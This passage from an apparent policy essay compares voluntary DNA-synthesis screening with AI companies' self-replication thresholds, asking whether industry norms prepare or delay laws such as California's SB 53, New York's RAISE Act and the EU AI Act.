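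Those reviewers cost money that companies outside the consortium did not have to spend. The price of synthetic DNA has fallen a long way since 2009 and skilled reviewers have not become cheaper, so checking an order can take up a larger share of its price. In a hypothetical case, a $5 check is 1 percent of the price of a $500 order, but 10 percent if cheaper technology brings the price down to $50. A laboratory ordering harmless genes gains nothing from the check, so a competitor that does not screen orders can undercut the members.

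Governments followed slowly. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance that closely resembled what the consortium was already doing. In April 2024 the White House issued a framework requiring researchers with federal money to buy from companies that screen. In May 2025, as the framework was about to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in December 2025, sixteen years after the companies began.

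Even the companies that screened orders were easier to fool than the norm suggested. In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. Nobody had routinely run such tests, so customers and governments could easily have believed the problem was largely solved.

The DNA screening case is the best historical evidence that a norm can last for years without becoming law, but it does not show that the norm caused the delay. Legislators had no known attack with synthetic DNA to respond to, so they might have been just as slow without the consortium, with less screening in the meantime. Frontier AI has fewer companies to bring into an agreement, and it has already had public incidents. But if a norm against self-replication also forbade ordinary cloud skills, companies outside the agreement could undercut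 it in the same way.

### Have norms prepared laws or delayed them?

California and the European Union provide the strongest evidence that industry norms prepare the way for legislation. Legislators in both places started from what companies were already doing, and California said so in its statute. The companies had also shown they could afford to publish safety frameworks, so it was hard for them to argue that a requirement to do so would ruin them.

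Lawmakers mostly wrote into law what companies were already doing. California's SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban survived. One explanation is that the voluntary practices limited how strict the law could be, because opponents of a stricter bill could point to them as an acceptable alternative. Another is that the industry's political power would have defeated the bans even without those practices. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund a political group that campaigned against the RAISE Act's sponsor, Alex Bores.

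If laws tend to follow industry practice, the details of a norm matter a great deal. The AI Act, drafted while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were putting replication thresholds into their first policies, mentions self-replication. SB 53 came in 2025, after all three had removed or downgraded those thresholds, and it doesn't mention replication. But the European code, also from 2025, does, so the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, a company that restored a demanding replication threshold and kept it would give legislators a tested rule to copy.

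Evidence of harm may matter more than either. In September 2026 Newsom signed 13 bills on children's online safety, including one that requires outside safety audits of companion chatbots, Lau and colleagues reported. Parents could tell legislators about particular children who had been hurt. Opponents of self-replicating models have had to ask for a law without such cases, because nobody has yet been hurt by one.

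The next Congress will provide a better test of the accord than the events of September 29. The accord will have prepared a law if the administration sends Congress a bill that copies the accord's outside audits and adds penalties, but it will have delayed one if officials or companies cite it as the reason to oppose such a bill. The standards authority's founders face a similar test. They could ask Congress for a statute and a federal supervisor, as the bankers of the 1930s did, or ask it to override the state laws and leave standards to them.

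Companies could also make delay less likely when they write the norm. They could publish draft legislation with the same threshold for replication, promise to support it, and set a date on which the voluntary version ends. Their 2023 promises to the White House had no such date, and most of the regulation meant to replace them still does not exist. A fixed expiry date would be risky, however, because Congress might miss it and leave nothing in place. A review date would be safer. An independent auditor would publish which companies had kept the norm, and legislators would then have to decide, using that record, whether to make it compulsory.
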